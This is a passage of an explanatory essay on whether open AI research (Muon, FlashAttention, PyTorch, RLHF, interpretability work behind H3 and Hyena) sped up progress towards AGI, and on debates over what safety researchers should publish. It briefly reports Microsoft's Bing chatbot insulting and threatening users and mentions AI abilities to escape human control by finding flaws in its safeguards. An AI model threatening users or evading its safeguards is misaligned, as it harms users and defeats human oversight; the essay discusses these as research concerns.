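Jordan did not know whether Muon would work on large models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, answered the question within about four months of the record. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon's advantage shrank on larger models and longer runs because some weights kept growing. They fixed this with weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Muon also made updates too small for some matrices and too large for others, depending on their shape. They corrected for shape and matched the typical size of AdamW's updates, so that developers could switch to Muon and keep their AdamW settings.

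Moonshot's researchers then trained five models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters with each optimizer, Muon and AdamW, after searching for good AdamW settings. Muon reached the same error with about 52% of the compute AdamW needed. They also trained a 16-billion-parameter model, Moonlight, with Muon and compared it partway through training with a copy trained with AdamW. Moonlight scored 37.2 on a programming test, compared with 29.3 for the copy, and 19.8 on a mathematics test, compared with 16.1. The two were almost equal on general knowledge, and Moonlight did slightly worse on one reasoning test. Moonshot released the model and its code for running Muon across many chips.

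Other companies soon adopted Muon. Moonshot trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a variant of it, and GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 were also trained with Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites both Jordan's and Moonshot's work and describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model for which DeepSeek used Muon on most of the weights. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using Muon as the main optimizer throughout training, along with another fix from Moonshot that stops attention scores from growing out of control.

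All of these models have open weights, and none was the most capable of its time. DeepSeek estimates that its model trails the frontier by three to six months. So the public record shows that Muon helped companies that trail the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not say which optimizers they use for their current models, but there are two hints that Muon has reached them. Jordan now works at OpenAI, and Noah Amsel, who helped improve Muon's third step, told the Simons Foundation that "frontier-scale" models and Microsoft Research use the improvement.

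### What Muon's saving is worth in months

By the measure in the opening section, a method that multiplies effective compute by m is worth ln m / ln g years, where g is the yearly growth factor. Moonshot's 52% gives an m of about 1.9, but other researchers found smaller gains. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) puts m at 1.55. Wen and colleagues found that the best optimizers of Muon's type were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with fewer than half a billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

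| Estimate | m | Worth at g = 4 | Worth at g = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1.9 | 5.7 months | 2.4 months |
| *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* | 1.55 | 3.8 months | 1.6 months |
| Wen and colleagues, small models | 1.4 | 2.9 months | 1.2 months |
| Wen and colleagues, 1.2 billion parameters | 1.1 | 25 days | 10 days |

Model size cannot explain the whole disagreement, since Moonshot and Wen's group tested models of similar size and got 1.9 and 1.1. If the advantage keeps shrinking as models grow, Muon offers almost no benefit at the frontier. The best evidence against that is Nvidia's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), which reports tests on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters. Muon matched or beat AdamW in these tests and kept improving as the batches got larger, while AdamW did not. Developers with more chips generally want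 larger batches to keep the chips busy, so this advantage is greatest for the richest companies.

Muon can also save compute without saving time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon won all 20 comparisons on equal data, but that AdamW finished first on small language models because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. This overhead mostly disappears at scale. In NVIDIA's tests on Kimi K2, each chip did 1,029 trillion useful training operations a second with Muon, about 2% fewer than the 1,051 trillion with AdamW.

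A factor of 1.3 to 1.5 seems reasonable for large models, which is worth two to four months at g = 4 and four to six weeks at g = 28. Even this is generous, because the saving applies to pre-training, and laboratories also use compute for fine-tuning, experiments and serving customers. Muon did no better than Adam when Moonshot used it to fine-tune a model that Alibaba had trained.

Muon's counterfactual lead, the other half of the measure, was probably short. Researchers had tried similar updates since 2015. Shampoo, an optimizer that Google researchers published in 2018, makes nearly the same update as Muon without its memory of past gradients. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed this out in September 2024 and recommended the fast approximation that Muon uses. Wen and colleagues found similar gains from several rival optimizers. Somebody would probably have combined these ideas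 within a year, though Adam's long dominance leaves some doubt.

If Muon's lead was one year, it ended in 2025, and Muon now affects the date of AGI only through what laboratories built on it in the meantime. A better optimizer mostly makes existing plans cheaper, so the share of progress that depended on Muon was probably small. If that share was one twentieth, AGI would arrive about 18 days sooner, and if it was one tenth, about five weeks sooner. Both estimates assume that the frontier laboratories used Muon and had nothing as good already.

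### What Muon's developers wanted

Jordan wanted to raise the standard of research on optimizers. He wrote that inflated claims waste the time and money of researchers and small laboratories who try to build on them, and damage their morale. But he also described an industry that was spending billions of dollars on training and was eager to spend less, so its adoption of Muon can hardly have surprised him.

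The mathematicians who improved Muon's third step had different reasons, and their work is the sort of accidental acceleration that the argument describes. Amsel, Robert Gower and David Persson, who worked at the Flatiron Institute and New York University, asked which values of a, b and c would give the best approximation in each round. Their answer, Polar Express, is now part of the contest's record entries. Gower is proud that it is mathematically optimal, and Persson was pleased to find that his training in classical numerical analysis could contribute to machine learning.

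The Simons Foundation, which funds the Flatiron Institute, presents the work as a way to reduce AI's use of electricity and water. Training the same model with less compute does save electricity, but a company that uses the saved compute to train a larger model uses as much electricity as before and gets a more capable system. Given how fast compute spending is growing, most of the saving has probably gone into larger models.

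Moonshot's acceleration was deliberate. Liu and colleagues begin their paper with the progress of language models towards artificial general intelligence, and end it by saying they hope to "accelerate the development of training methods" by releasing their work.

### FlashAttention

Muon reduces the amount of training a model needs. FlashAttention makes each step of training faster without changing the result. Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford released it in May 2022.

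FlashAttention works by avoiding slow memory. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster one on the chip itself. On Nvidia's A100, the main memory holds 40 or 80 gigabytes and moves up to about 2 terabytes a second, while the on-chip memory holds about 20 megabytes and is roughly ten times as fast. Attention compares every word with every other, so a passage of 8,000 words produces 64 million scores, or 128 megabytes, for each of the many attention calculations in the network. Older programs wrote these scores to main memory, read them back to turn them into weights, wrote the weights out, and read them again to average the values. The arithmetic circuits were idle for much of that time.

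FlashAttention loads a small block of queries, keys and values into on-chip memory, finishes all the work on that block, and moves to the next. The full table never exists. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a total over the whole row, which the program does not know until it has seen every block. So for each query it keeps the largest score so far (r), a running total (z) and a running weighted sum of the values (o). When a new score s arrives with value v, and r′ is the larger of r and s, the program updates them like this:

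z ← e^(r−r′) z + e^(s−r′)

o ← e^(r−r′) o + e^(s−r′) v

It then sets r to r′. At the end of the row, o / z is exactly the average that ordinary attention would give. When the program later calculates gradients, it recomputes the scores instead of storing them. This requires more arithmetic but is still faster, because arithmetic is fast compared with moving data.

With FlashAttention, Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 about three times as fast as with Hugging Face's code, but only about 1.7 times as fast as with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software. On BERT, they beat Nvidia's record training time by 15%. FlashAttention helped less when the existing code was better, so a frontier laboratory, whose code was presumably good, would have gained less from it. The second version, released in 2023, was about twice as fast as the first, and the third, released in 2024, was up to twice as fast as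 the second on H100 chips.

FlashAttention spread within a year of its release. Meta used part of the code to train its first LLaMA models, announced in February 2023, and PyTorch added FlashAttention the following month. Engineers from Nvidia and Meta helped write the third version. By 2024 it was so standard that Karpathy's starting code for the speed contest included it.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of Gundlach's team, gives a rough ceiling for FlashAttention's effect on cost. The cost of training GPT-2 fell between 2019 and 2024, and after allowing for cheaper chips and better use of data, a factor of about 2.25 is left for all improvements that make chips do the same arithmetic faster. FlashAttention is only one of these, and the data are so noisy that the true factor could be close to one. But the essay argues that such tools matter less for cutting costs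 than for making larger models practical. This fits the aim of Dao's group, which was to let Transformers handle longer text without approximations. Models that read whole books or large programs would be much harder to build if they had to store the full table of attention scores.

The lead was probably short here too, perhaps six months to a year. In December 2021, five months before FlashAttention, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google published a way to calculate attention without storing the table. They were trying to save memory and did not make the calculation faster, but Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to find a faster version.

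### A system for two gaming cards

Some open tools do very little to advance the frontier. In March 2024, Howard's company Answer.AI released a system for fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on two gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. The company built it with Tim Dettmers of the University of Washington and engineers from Hugging Face.

At the usual two bytes per weight, a model of this size takes up 140 gigabytes. Ordinary training also has to store gradients and Adam's running averages, which brings the total to over a thousand. The system combines two existing methods to fit this into 48:

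- QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues had published in 2023, compresses each weight to four bits, so the model needs only 35 gigabytes. It then freezes those weights and trains a small number of extra ones, which need little memory.
- FSDP (fully sharded data parallel), which Meta's engineers had built for large clusters, splits the model between the cards. Each card stores half and briefly borrows the rest of a layer when it needs it.

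FSDP and QLoRA did not work together at first, because FSDP could split only floating-point numbers and the QLoRA software stored its compressed weights as integers. Much of Answer.AI's work went into removing obstacles like this one.

For a student or a small company, the system replaced hardware that costs many times more. A frontier laboratory has thousands of chips with far more memory and fast connections between them, so it has no reason to accept the loss of speed and precision. In the terms of Pilz and colleagues, nearly all of the system's effect is an access effect rather than a performance effect. Answer.AI wanted to let ordinary people train large models, and this tool suits that aim much better than ULMFiT did. A researcher who wants to spread AI without speeding up the frontier can look for problems that only people with little hardware have.

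### Do the large laboratories have their own tools?

Frontier laboratories may have had private equivalents of Muon and FlashAttention, in which case they learned nothing from the publications. They can afford the research. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so a 1% saving would be worth about $100 million a quarter.

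But AI companies that could have found Muon themselves had not necessarily done so. Google and Meta researchers had both published working versions of Shampoo, a close relative of Muon, before Muon existed. Meta still trained Llama 3 with AdamW, and nearly every other company that disclosed its optimizer before 2025 also used AdamW. Companies that didn't disclose theirs may have used something better, but OpenAI's decision to hire Jordan suggests that it saw value in his work.

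Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models from 2022 to 2025 and estimated how much of the difference in performance came from compute, from progress shared by all developers, and from each developer's own techniques. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of the differences, which leaves little room for a secret technique that only one leading laboratory has. The result does not rule out secrets that several laboratories found separately, because a technique they all use would not create performance differences between them.

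Nobody has measured what share of the frontier's algorithmic progress comes from published work. The speed contest gives an estimate for a small model, because each record comes with its code and often the source of the idea. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and made training 31 times as fast. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by 3.0, and ideas that began in the contest by 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, just over half of the gain came from direct borrowing and about a seventh from new ideas. Contestants can borrow only what is public, so the share that comes from published work must be lower at a company with its own research staff.

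For large models, the best evidence is that Google and DeepMind published both of the changes to which Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains up to 2023. Google would have had them even without publication, but OpenAI and Anthropic might not. More recent estimates are weaker evidence of where the gains came from. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that the contest's methods improved by about 1.6 times a year, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for language models, cited in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is that the compute needed halves every eight months, an improvement of 2.8 times a year. Private discoveries could explain part of that gap, but so could better data, which the contest does not allow, and methods that help only large models.

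AI may also make private equivalents easier to find. In May 2026, Prime Intellect reported that AI agents had beaten the human record in a version of the contest devoted to optimizers. The agents were good at testing and combining methods, but they had few new ideas and repeatedly needed human records to build on. Models have improved a good deal since then. For now, though, published ideas may be more useful to a laboratory than they used to be, because its agents can try thousands of variations on each one.

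### PyTorch

Nearly everything in this section runs on PyTorch, an open software library that Facebook researchers released in 2017. A researcher describes a model in ordinary Python, and PyTorch calculates the gradients and runs the work on GPUs. Without such a library, each team would have to work out its gradients by hand or write software to do it, and check it again whenever the model changed. "PyTorch: An Imperative Style, High-Performance Deep Learning Library" describes the project's goals as putting researchers first and making models easy to write and debug, while giving up as little speed as possible.

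Frontier labs benefited from PyTorch early. OpenAI made it its standard library in January 2020 and said that the change had cut the time needed to try out ideas in generative modelling from weeks to days. The speedup to research as a whole was probably smaller, because OpenAI was comparing PyTorch with the tools it had used before, and trying out an idea is only one part of research. Other libraries were also available. Google had released TensorFlow in 2015, a Japanese company's Chainer already worked in much the same way as PyTorch, and Google later trained its Gemini models with its own JAX library. Without PyTorch, most researchers would have used one of these, and the delay might have been a few months.

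It is much harder to imagine the field with no open library. The large companies would have written their own, as Google did before TensorFlow, but new employees would have had to learn their employer's library from scratch, and code from one laboratory would not have run at another. We can't sensibly measure a value of m for the formula, because researchers used these libraries to develop almost every other method whose value anyone has measured.

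PyTorch also affects how quickly other tools spread. It now includes both Jordan's and Moonshot's versions of Muon, so a developer can try either by changing a few lines. One contestant made training 30% faster just by switching to a new PyTorch feature for attention, a gain almost as large as the one Jordan got from inventing Muon. According to *Dion3* (2026), Moonshot could run Muon efficiently on a large cluster partly because earlier versions of PyTorch and Megatron-LM divided data among chips in a way that suited it. The engineers did not choose that arrangement with Muon in mind, and later versions have dropped it.

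## RLHF and interpretability: alignment research that improved products

The developers of Muon and PyTorch wanted to make AI cheaper or easier to build. Alignment researchers want AI systems to pursue what people intend, and many of them fear that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to ensure that, so they have a strong reason not to speed it up. Yet one of their methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn language models into a product with 100 million users. Their interpretability research also gave engineers ideas for an alternative to attention that needs less compute.

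### How RLHF works

A pre-trained model may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. RLHF uses people's judgements to change this. For a language model, it usually has four steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of requests, and developers fine-tune the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and contractors rank the answers.
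3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings by giving every answer a score.
4. The model answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with a simple formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then:

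P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. A one-point lead means about 73% of people should prefer A, and a two-point lead means 88%.

The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a model trained against it for too long learns to give strange answers that score well but people dislike. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the version they had after step 1.

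Step 1 alone is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation. The later steps make use of people's ability to recognise a better answer than they could write, which they can often do, and let the model learn from its bad answers as well as from good ones. John Schulman, who according to Manke led the team that developed ChatGPT, described the aim to Patel, in *John Schulman*, as "producing outputs that humans will like and find useful". The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* divides the work similarly, with imitation teaching the question-and-answer format and RLHF then improving the response as a whole.

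### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a model's actions and train it to do what they rate highly. As he recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, most researchers at the time thought human judgements were too expensive for this. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so others would start on its deeper problems, such as what to do when people can't tell whether an action is good.

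In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. About 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano had considered using artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

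Applying RLHF to language took longer. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, later GPT's lead author, helped Christiano build a version with a recurrent language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. A team led by Geoffrey Irving, and later by Christiano, succeeded with Transformers, so alignment researchers were also borrowing from Google's published work. In 2020 the team reported that people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

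OpenAI then applied RLHF to a wide range of requests. Ouyang and colleagues described the result, InstructGPT, in March 2022. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3.

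The contractors were mostly judging how well a model did what the user asked, so the factor of 135 in model size shouldn't be counted as effective compute. If it were, it would be worth three and a half years of progress at g = 4. GPT-3 still contained far more knowledge than the small InstructGPT, and users could bring out much of it by putting a few examples in the prompt. RLHF even lowered scores on some standard tests until the developers mixed ordinary web text back into the training. RLHF made existing abilities much easier to use, so it would affect the date of AGI mainly by bringing in money and attention.

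On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a version of GPT-3.5 that it had trained for conversation using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), much as it had trained InstructGPT. Analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, faster growth than any consumer application before it.

### Did RLHF bring AGI closer?

Christiano published his assessment of RLHF two months after ChatGPT's release. He had left OpenAI in early 2021, but he was judging his own work. He "wildly" guessed that his part in RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who sped up AI the most from 2017 to 2020, but not the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The last two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

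He thought the effect was small because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious faults. He also thought companies would have developed RLHF themselves once their models were valuable enough. Holding it back would, in his view, have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly when they saw what it could do, which would have undone some of the delay.

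Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the replies to Christiano's essay that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He put total annual investment at $200–500 billion, of which perhaps $50–125 billion depended on how well products did, so he was crediting ChatGPT with 8–20% of that portion.

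Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, AGI would come one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought much of the new money would go to companies aiming directly at AGI. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. He was even more worried that Google and Microsoft had joined the race, because he thought they were less careful than the existing labs and better able to resist regulation.

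With hindsight, $10 billion looks far too low, since Anthropic alone now spends about that much on compute and infrastructure every quarter. But much of the boom would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano argued that the public had not noticed how good language models had become and would have found out by GPT-4's release at the latest, 15 weeks after ChatGPT's. If GPT-4 would have set off an equal boom, then ChatGPT moved the boom forward by 15 weeks at most, and AGI by less, because chips and research were improving anyway. Habryka's upper figure is therefore close to the limit, unless GPT-4 would have impressed people much less without ChatGPT.

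Another commenter objected that if companies would soon have invented RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano replied that most science mainly makes things happen sooner, and that an early start gave alignment researchers time to work on the next problem. Both the benefit and the harm are therefore limited by how much sooner RLHF arrived. He conceded that the benefit had been smaller than he hoped. He had expected more ambitious methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, to start working on fairly small models, but he underestimated the required size by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could have worked on something else until larger models were available.

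### Would imitation have been enough?

RLHF deserves less credit for ChatGPT's effect if OpenAI could have built something similar through imitation, as Christiano thought it could. His main evidence was a comparison of two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI used RLHF only on the second, and he had seen real but modest differences between them. He thought ChatGPT succeeded more because it was free, easy to use and trained for conversation than because of RLHF.

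Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 does not isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 partly on the model's own answers that people had rated highest, so human judgements had already improved it. OpenAI may also have used different pre-training data for text-davinci-003. One user who had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation found it unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was clearly better.

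Schulman's view falls in between. According to TwinMind's automatic summary of an interview with him, outsiders with access to GPT-3.5 could have come close to ChatGPT by fine-tuning alone. They would have needed several rounds of fine-tuning, with people editing the model's answers each time, because models don't easily match text that humans write from scratch.

Later evidence also favours imitation. In May 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. In 65% of comparisons, people judged its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003. By then, though, researchers could already see from existing assistants what good answers looked like.

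Habryka's best counterexample was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023. If Microsoft trained it without RLHF, as one well-informed observer guessed, then imitation produced a chatbot that was hard to sell. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Bing often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA, which both lacked RLHF, did not. Average quality may also be the wrong test, because a large company worries most about the worst answers hostile users can provoke, and RLHF is probably better than imitation at preventing those.

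By early 2022, Google had already used imitation to train a fluent chatbot, LaMDA. Google kept it from general release, so the decision to launch mattered as much as the training method. Without RLHF, OpenAI could probably have released a somewhat cruder ChatGPT within a few months of the real one. If RLHF accounts for a quarter to a half of ChatGPT's effect, and ChatGPT brought AGI closer by one to fifteen weeks, then RLHF brought it closer by between two days and about seven weeks. One to three weeks seems most likely.

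That estimate could be too low because of a later effect. Laboratories now also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which improves a model's abilities directly, and they presumably reused some of the software and skills they built for RLHF. But reinforcement learning was already a large field with famous successes in games, and companies had strong reasons to try it on language models.

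### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

RLHF unsurprisingly improved products, since it was meant to change how models behave. Interpretability researchers study how a trained network works inside, partly hoping to detect models that deceive their users. They do not need to improve the network, but understanding it better may show others how to improve it.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described parts of Transformers that they called induction heads. Suppose a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and, a page later, "Dr" again. An attention head in an early layer has marked each word with the word before it. A head in a later layer uses these marks to locate the word that followed "Dr" earlier, "Okafor", and makes it more likely as the next word. Olsson and colleagues argued that this mechanism accounts for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

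A Stanford group used this idea to diagnose a rival to attention. With attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. A state space model instead carries a summary x of fixed size through the text. For each input u it calculates a new summary and an output y:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. The computation needed grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but these models were worse than Transformers at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues looked for the reason by testing them on two toy problems based on Olsson's work. In the first, the model is given a string of symbols containing a special marker. When the marker appears again, the model has to output the symbol that followed it the first time. In the second, the model is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", followed by "a",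 and has to answer "2".

| Layer | Marker task | Pairs task | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The older state space models failed at the toy problems and did worse on real text. The group, which included FlashAttention's developer Tri Dao, concluded that these models could not remember what came after a particular symbol or compare symbols far apart. They designed H3 to do both:

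output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are queries, keys and values, as in attention, and ⊙ means multiplying them number by number. The shift model keeps the last few symbols, so the layer can detect when "a" has just appeared. The first multiplication then passes the next symbol, "2", to the diagonal model, which stores it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication outputs the "2".

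Fu and colleagues also trained versions that kept two ordinary attention layers. With H3 in the other layers, perplexity fell to 19.6, better than the Transformer's. With Gated State Spaces there instead, it reached 19.8, even though Gated State Spaces had failed both toy problems. Once a model had a little attention, the layer that interpretability inspired made hardly any difference. The hybrids did generate text 2.4 times as fast as Transformers, and the group trained them with up to 2.7 billion parameters.

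Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They replaced its state space models with long filters generated by a small network, and alternated these filters with multiplications any number of times. They also used recall tasks from interpretability research to choose the design. With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer on a standard collection of text using 20% less training compute. On sequences of 64,000 words or word pieces, it ran 100 times as fast as FlashAttention.

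A 20% saving means m = 1.25, which is equivalent to about two months at g = 4 and three and a half weeks at g = 28. These figures assume the saving holds for models a thousand times larger and that frontier laboratories use the methods behind it, and neither is known.

### What became of them

Descendants of H3 and Hyena are in use, though neither replaced the Transformer. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) credits H3 as the first to close most of the gap between state space models and attention, and describes H3's GPU code as a direct ancestor of later, faster programs. H3 applied the same fixed matrices to every word. In December 2023, Dao and Albert Gu removed that limitation in Mamba, where the information retained can depend on each word. They again used an induction task to test it. Nvidia's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0, both from 2025, combine many Mamba layers with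 a few attention layers. The biologists' DNA model Evo 2 uses a successor of Hyena.

As with Muon, the language models known to use these designs have open weights and are less capable than frontier models. The leading companies may privately use similar designs, especially for long texts.

Anthropic's findings also gave the Stanford group only a short head start. According to *Zoology* (2023), researchers had studied recall of paired items since 1969 and tested neural networks on it since at least 2014. Anthropic added evidence that the skill matters in large language models. The Stanford group was already working on state space models and would probably have found the weakness on its own within a year, since it only had to run an old test.

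H3 still worried people. *Interpretability externalities case study*, a LessWrong post, presented it as the first real example of a danger that had seemed theoretical. In the comments, alignment researcher Lawrence Chan replied that, as far as he knew, none of the earlier advances that their authors credited to interpretability had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Most attempts to build extra structure into networks stop helping as the networks grow. Mamba's later success makes Chan's reply somewhat weaker.

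*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* claims much more for the field, arguing that the study of attention's quirks has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". But what it counts as interpretability includes informal analysis by engineers who were trying to improve their models. Including this work makes interpretability look more useful for capabilities, but it also means the improvements are less likely to have come from safety researchers.

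### Publishing interpretability research

H3 was one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Chan wrote a 2023 guide to publishing interpretability research. They distinguish three ways such research can advance capabilities. A finding may directly improve models, it may give someone else an idea, as happened with H3, or a tool may help developers find and fix faults faster. They knew of no finding that had directly improved models.

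They did not find this very reassuring. They thought the understanding that makes interpretability useful for safety also makes it useful for capabilities, so its poor record on capabilities may only show that it is still too weak for either. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers they consulted, thought that reliably detecting deception would require understanding a language model well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. Someone who could do that could probably also design much better models.

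Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case. They think researchers should first show work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely. They consider basic insights into how networks learn the riskiest, and methods that only detect something in a model much safer. One more example of a known mechanism carries very little risk. They also warn against being reassured by a good record, because a few publications have most of the impact, so five harmless papers are weak evidence that a sixth, more important one will be harmless.

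Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, said that the choice of research matters more than the choice to publish. In his view, if a result would be harmful to publish, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He opposed secrecy because the field needs many more people, including academics who don't care about alignment. A commenter on the H3 case also thought the choice of research mattered, but he wanted researchers to study models' values in particular, arguing that general exploration mostly turns up capabilities, which are easier to find.

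### Leake's argument and the reply from relative size

In 2024, Tamsin Leake, who founded the alignment organisation Orthogonal, asked alignment researchers to stop publishing ideas about AI altogether. She argues that almost no research helps only alignment, because a design for a safe AI is usually a few changes away from an unsafe one. Far more people, with far more money, are trying to build powerful AI than safe AI, so those building powerful AI will make more use of anything public. She proposes judging a publication by whether it helps alignment more than capabilities, and thinks work that fails this test should stay private even if its effect would be small. She accepts that secrecy would slow alignment research too, but considers that better than the status quo.

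Her critics drew the opposite conclusion from the numbers. If ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and the two groups are equally able, then moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up that work by less than 10%. Their accidental contribution must be smaller still, but secrecy could easily halve the speed of safety research. Leo Gao, then at OpenAI, added that laboratories ignore most ideas because they already have too many, and that they lack evidence about which ones work. Chan observed that a researcher who has that evidence has usually run the experiments to get it, and ought to notice that this is capabilities research.

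A rough calculation from an earlier round of the debate makes the argument easier to check. Let A be safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, B their accidental effect on capabilities relative to working on capabilities directly, and C how much worse it is to accelerate capabilities by a month than it is good to accelerate safety by a month. The harm, as a share of the benefit, is then A × B × C. With C = 10:

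| B | Harm if A is 1% | Harm if A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% of the benefit | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

The answer depends almost entirely on B. For most safety papers, even 0.1 seems high, and Leake's advice would then do far more harm than good. But B can be well above 1 for work that solves a commercial problem, and RLHF may be an example. Habryka replied to Leake's critics that methods which make AI do what its users want also make it more profitable, and that profits attract investment. Such methods are a small part of safety research, and researchers can often recognise them in advance, because a company would pay for the result.

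The comparison of numbers also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for a large part of the past decade's progress and both had founders who worried about AI's dangers. Christiano thought the best case against his community was that its members had helped to train language models at all, with or without RLHF. Withholding papers would not have prevented them from helping to train those models.

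### Measurements of the overlap

Researchers have measured parts of the overlap between safety and capabilities, but no study seems to estimate B. The closest is *Safetywashing* (2024), which compares models' scores on safety tests with a single score for general capability. Many of the safety scores rise with capability. A laboratory could therefore train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, and a researcher trying to raise such a score may end up doing capabilities research. Researchers can't easily predict which tests have this problem, so the paper recommends that every new safety test report its correlation with capability. It also points to methods that made models more robust without making them generally more capable. But a correlation between two scores does not show whether safety research caused any of the capability gains.

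A 2026 analysis, *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, examines the reverse effect, how much safety research depends on advances in AI. It used a language model to rate 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 by how much their main result depended on frontier models. Only 2.7% were rated as needing a frontier model, while 64.4% needed either no model or one well behind the frontier. For interpretability, that second share was 86.5%. The most-cited papers needed frontier models more often, but still only 7.3% of the time.

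These figures weaken Christiano's argument that acceleration does little harm because most useful safety work has to wait for more dangerous models. At least until 2025, much of that work did not have to wait, though the ratings cannot show which results mattered most. The figures are weak evidence about B, since Olsson's group found induction heads in tiny models as well as large ones, and H3's designers still used the finding.

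The dispute has moved on to safety researchers who improve capabilities on purpose. Some want to make AI better at philosophy and other questions without clear right answers, so that it can help with alignment research. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, a 2026 LessWrong post, objects that weakness in this kind of reasoning also holds back automated AI research. Narrow methods can lead to broader advances too. Asking models to "think step by step", for example, began as a prompting technique and led to new kinds of training.

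One supporter of this work replied that a speaker of a rare language could teach it to a model without making the model any better at ethics, and that training on philosophy should do little for engineering. He also argued that laboratories already push general abilities so hard that outsiders can add almost nothing, which means L in the formula is close to zero. He was more worried about abilities that would help an AI escape human control and that no company is trying to improve, such as finding flaws in the safeguards around it. Safety researchers who study those abilities could have a large effect because nobody else is working on them.

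## MIRI, Conjecture and EleutherAI: three policies on what to publish

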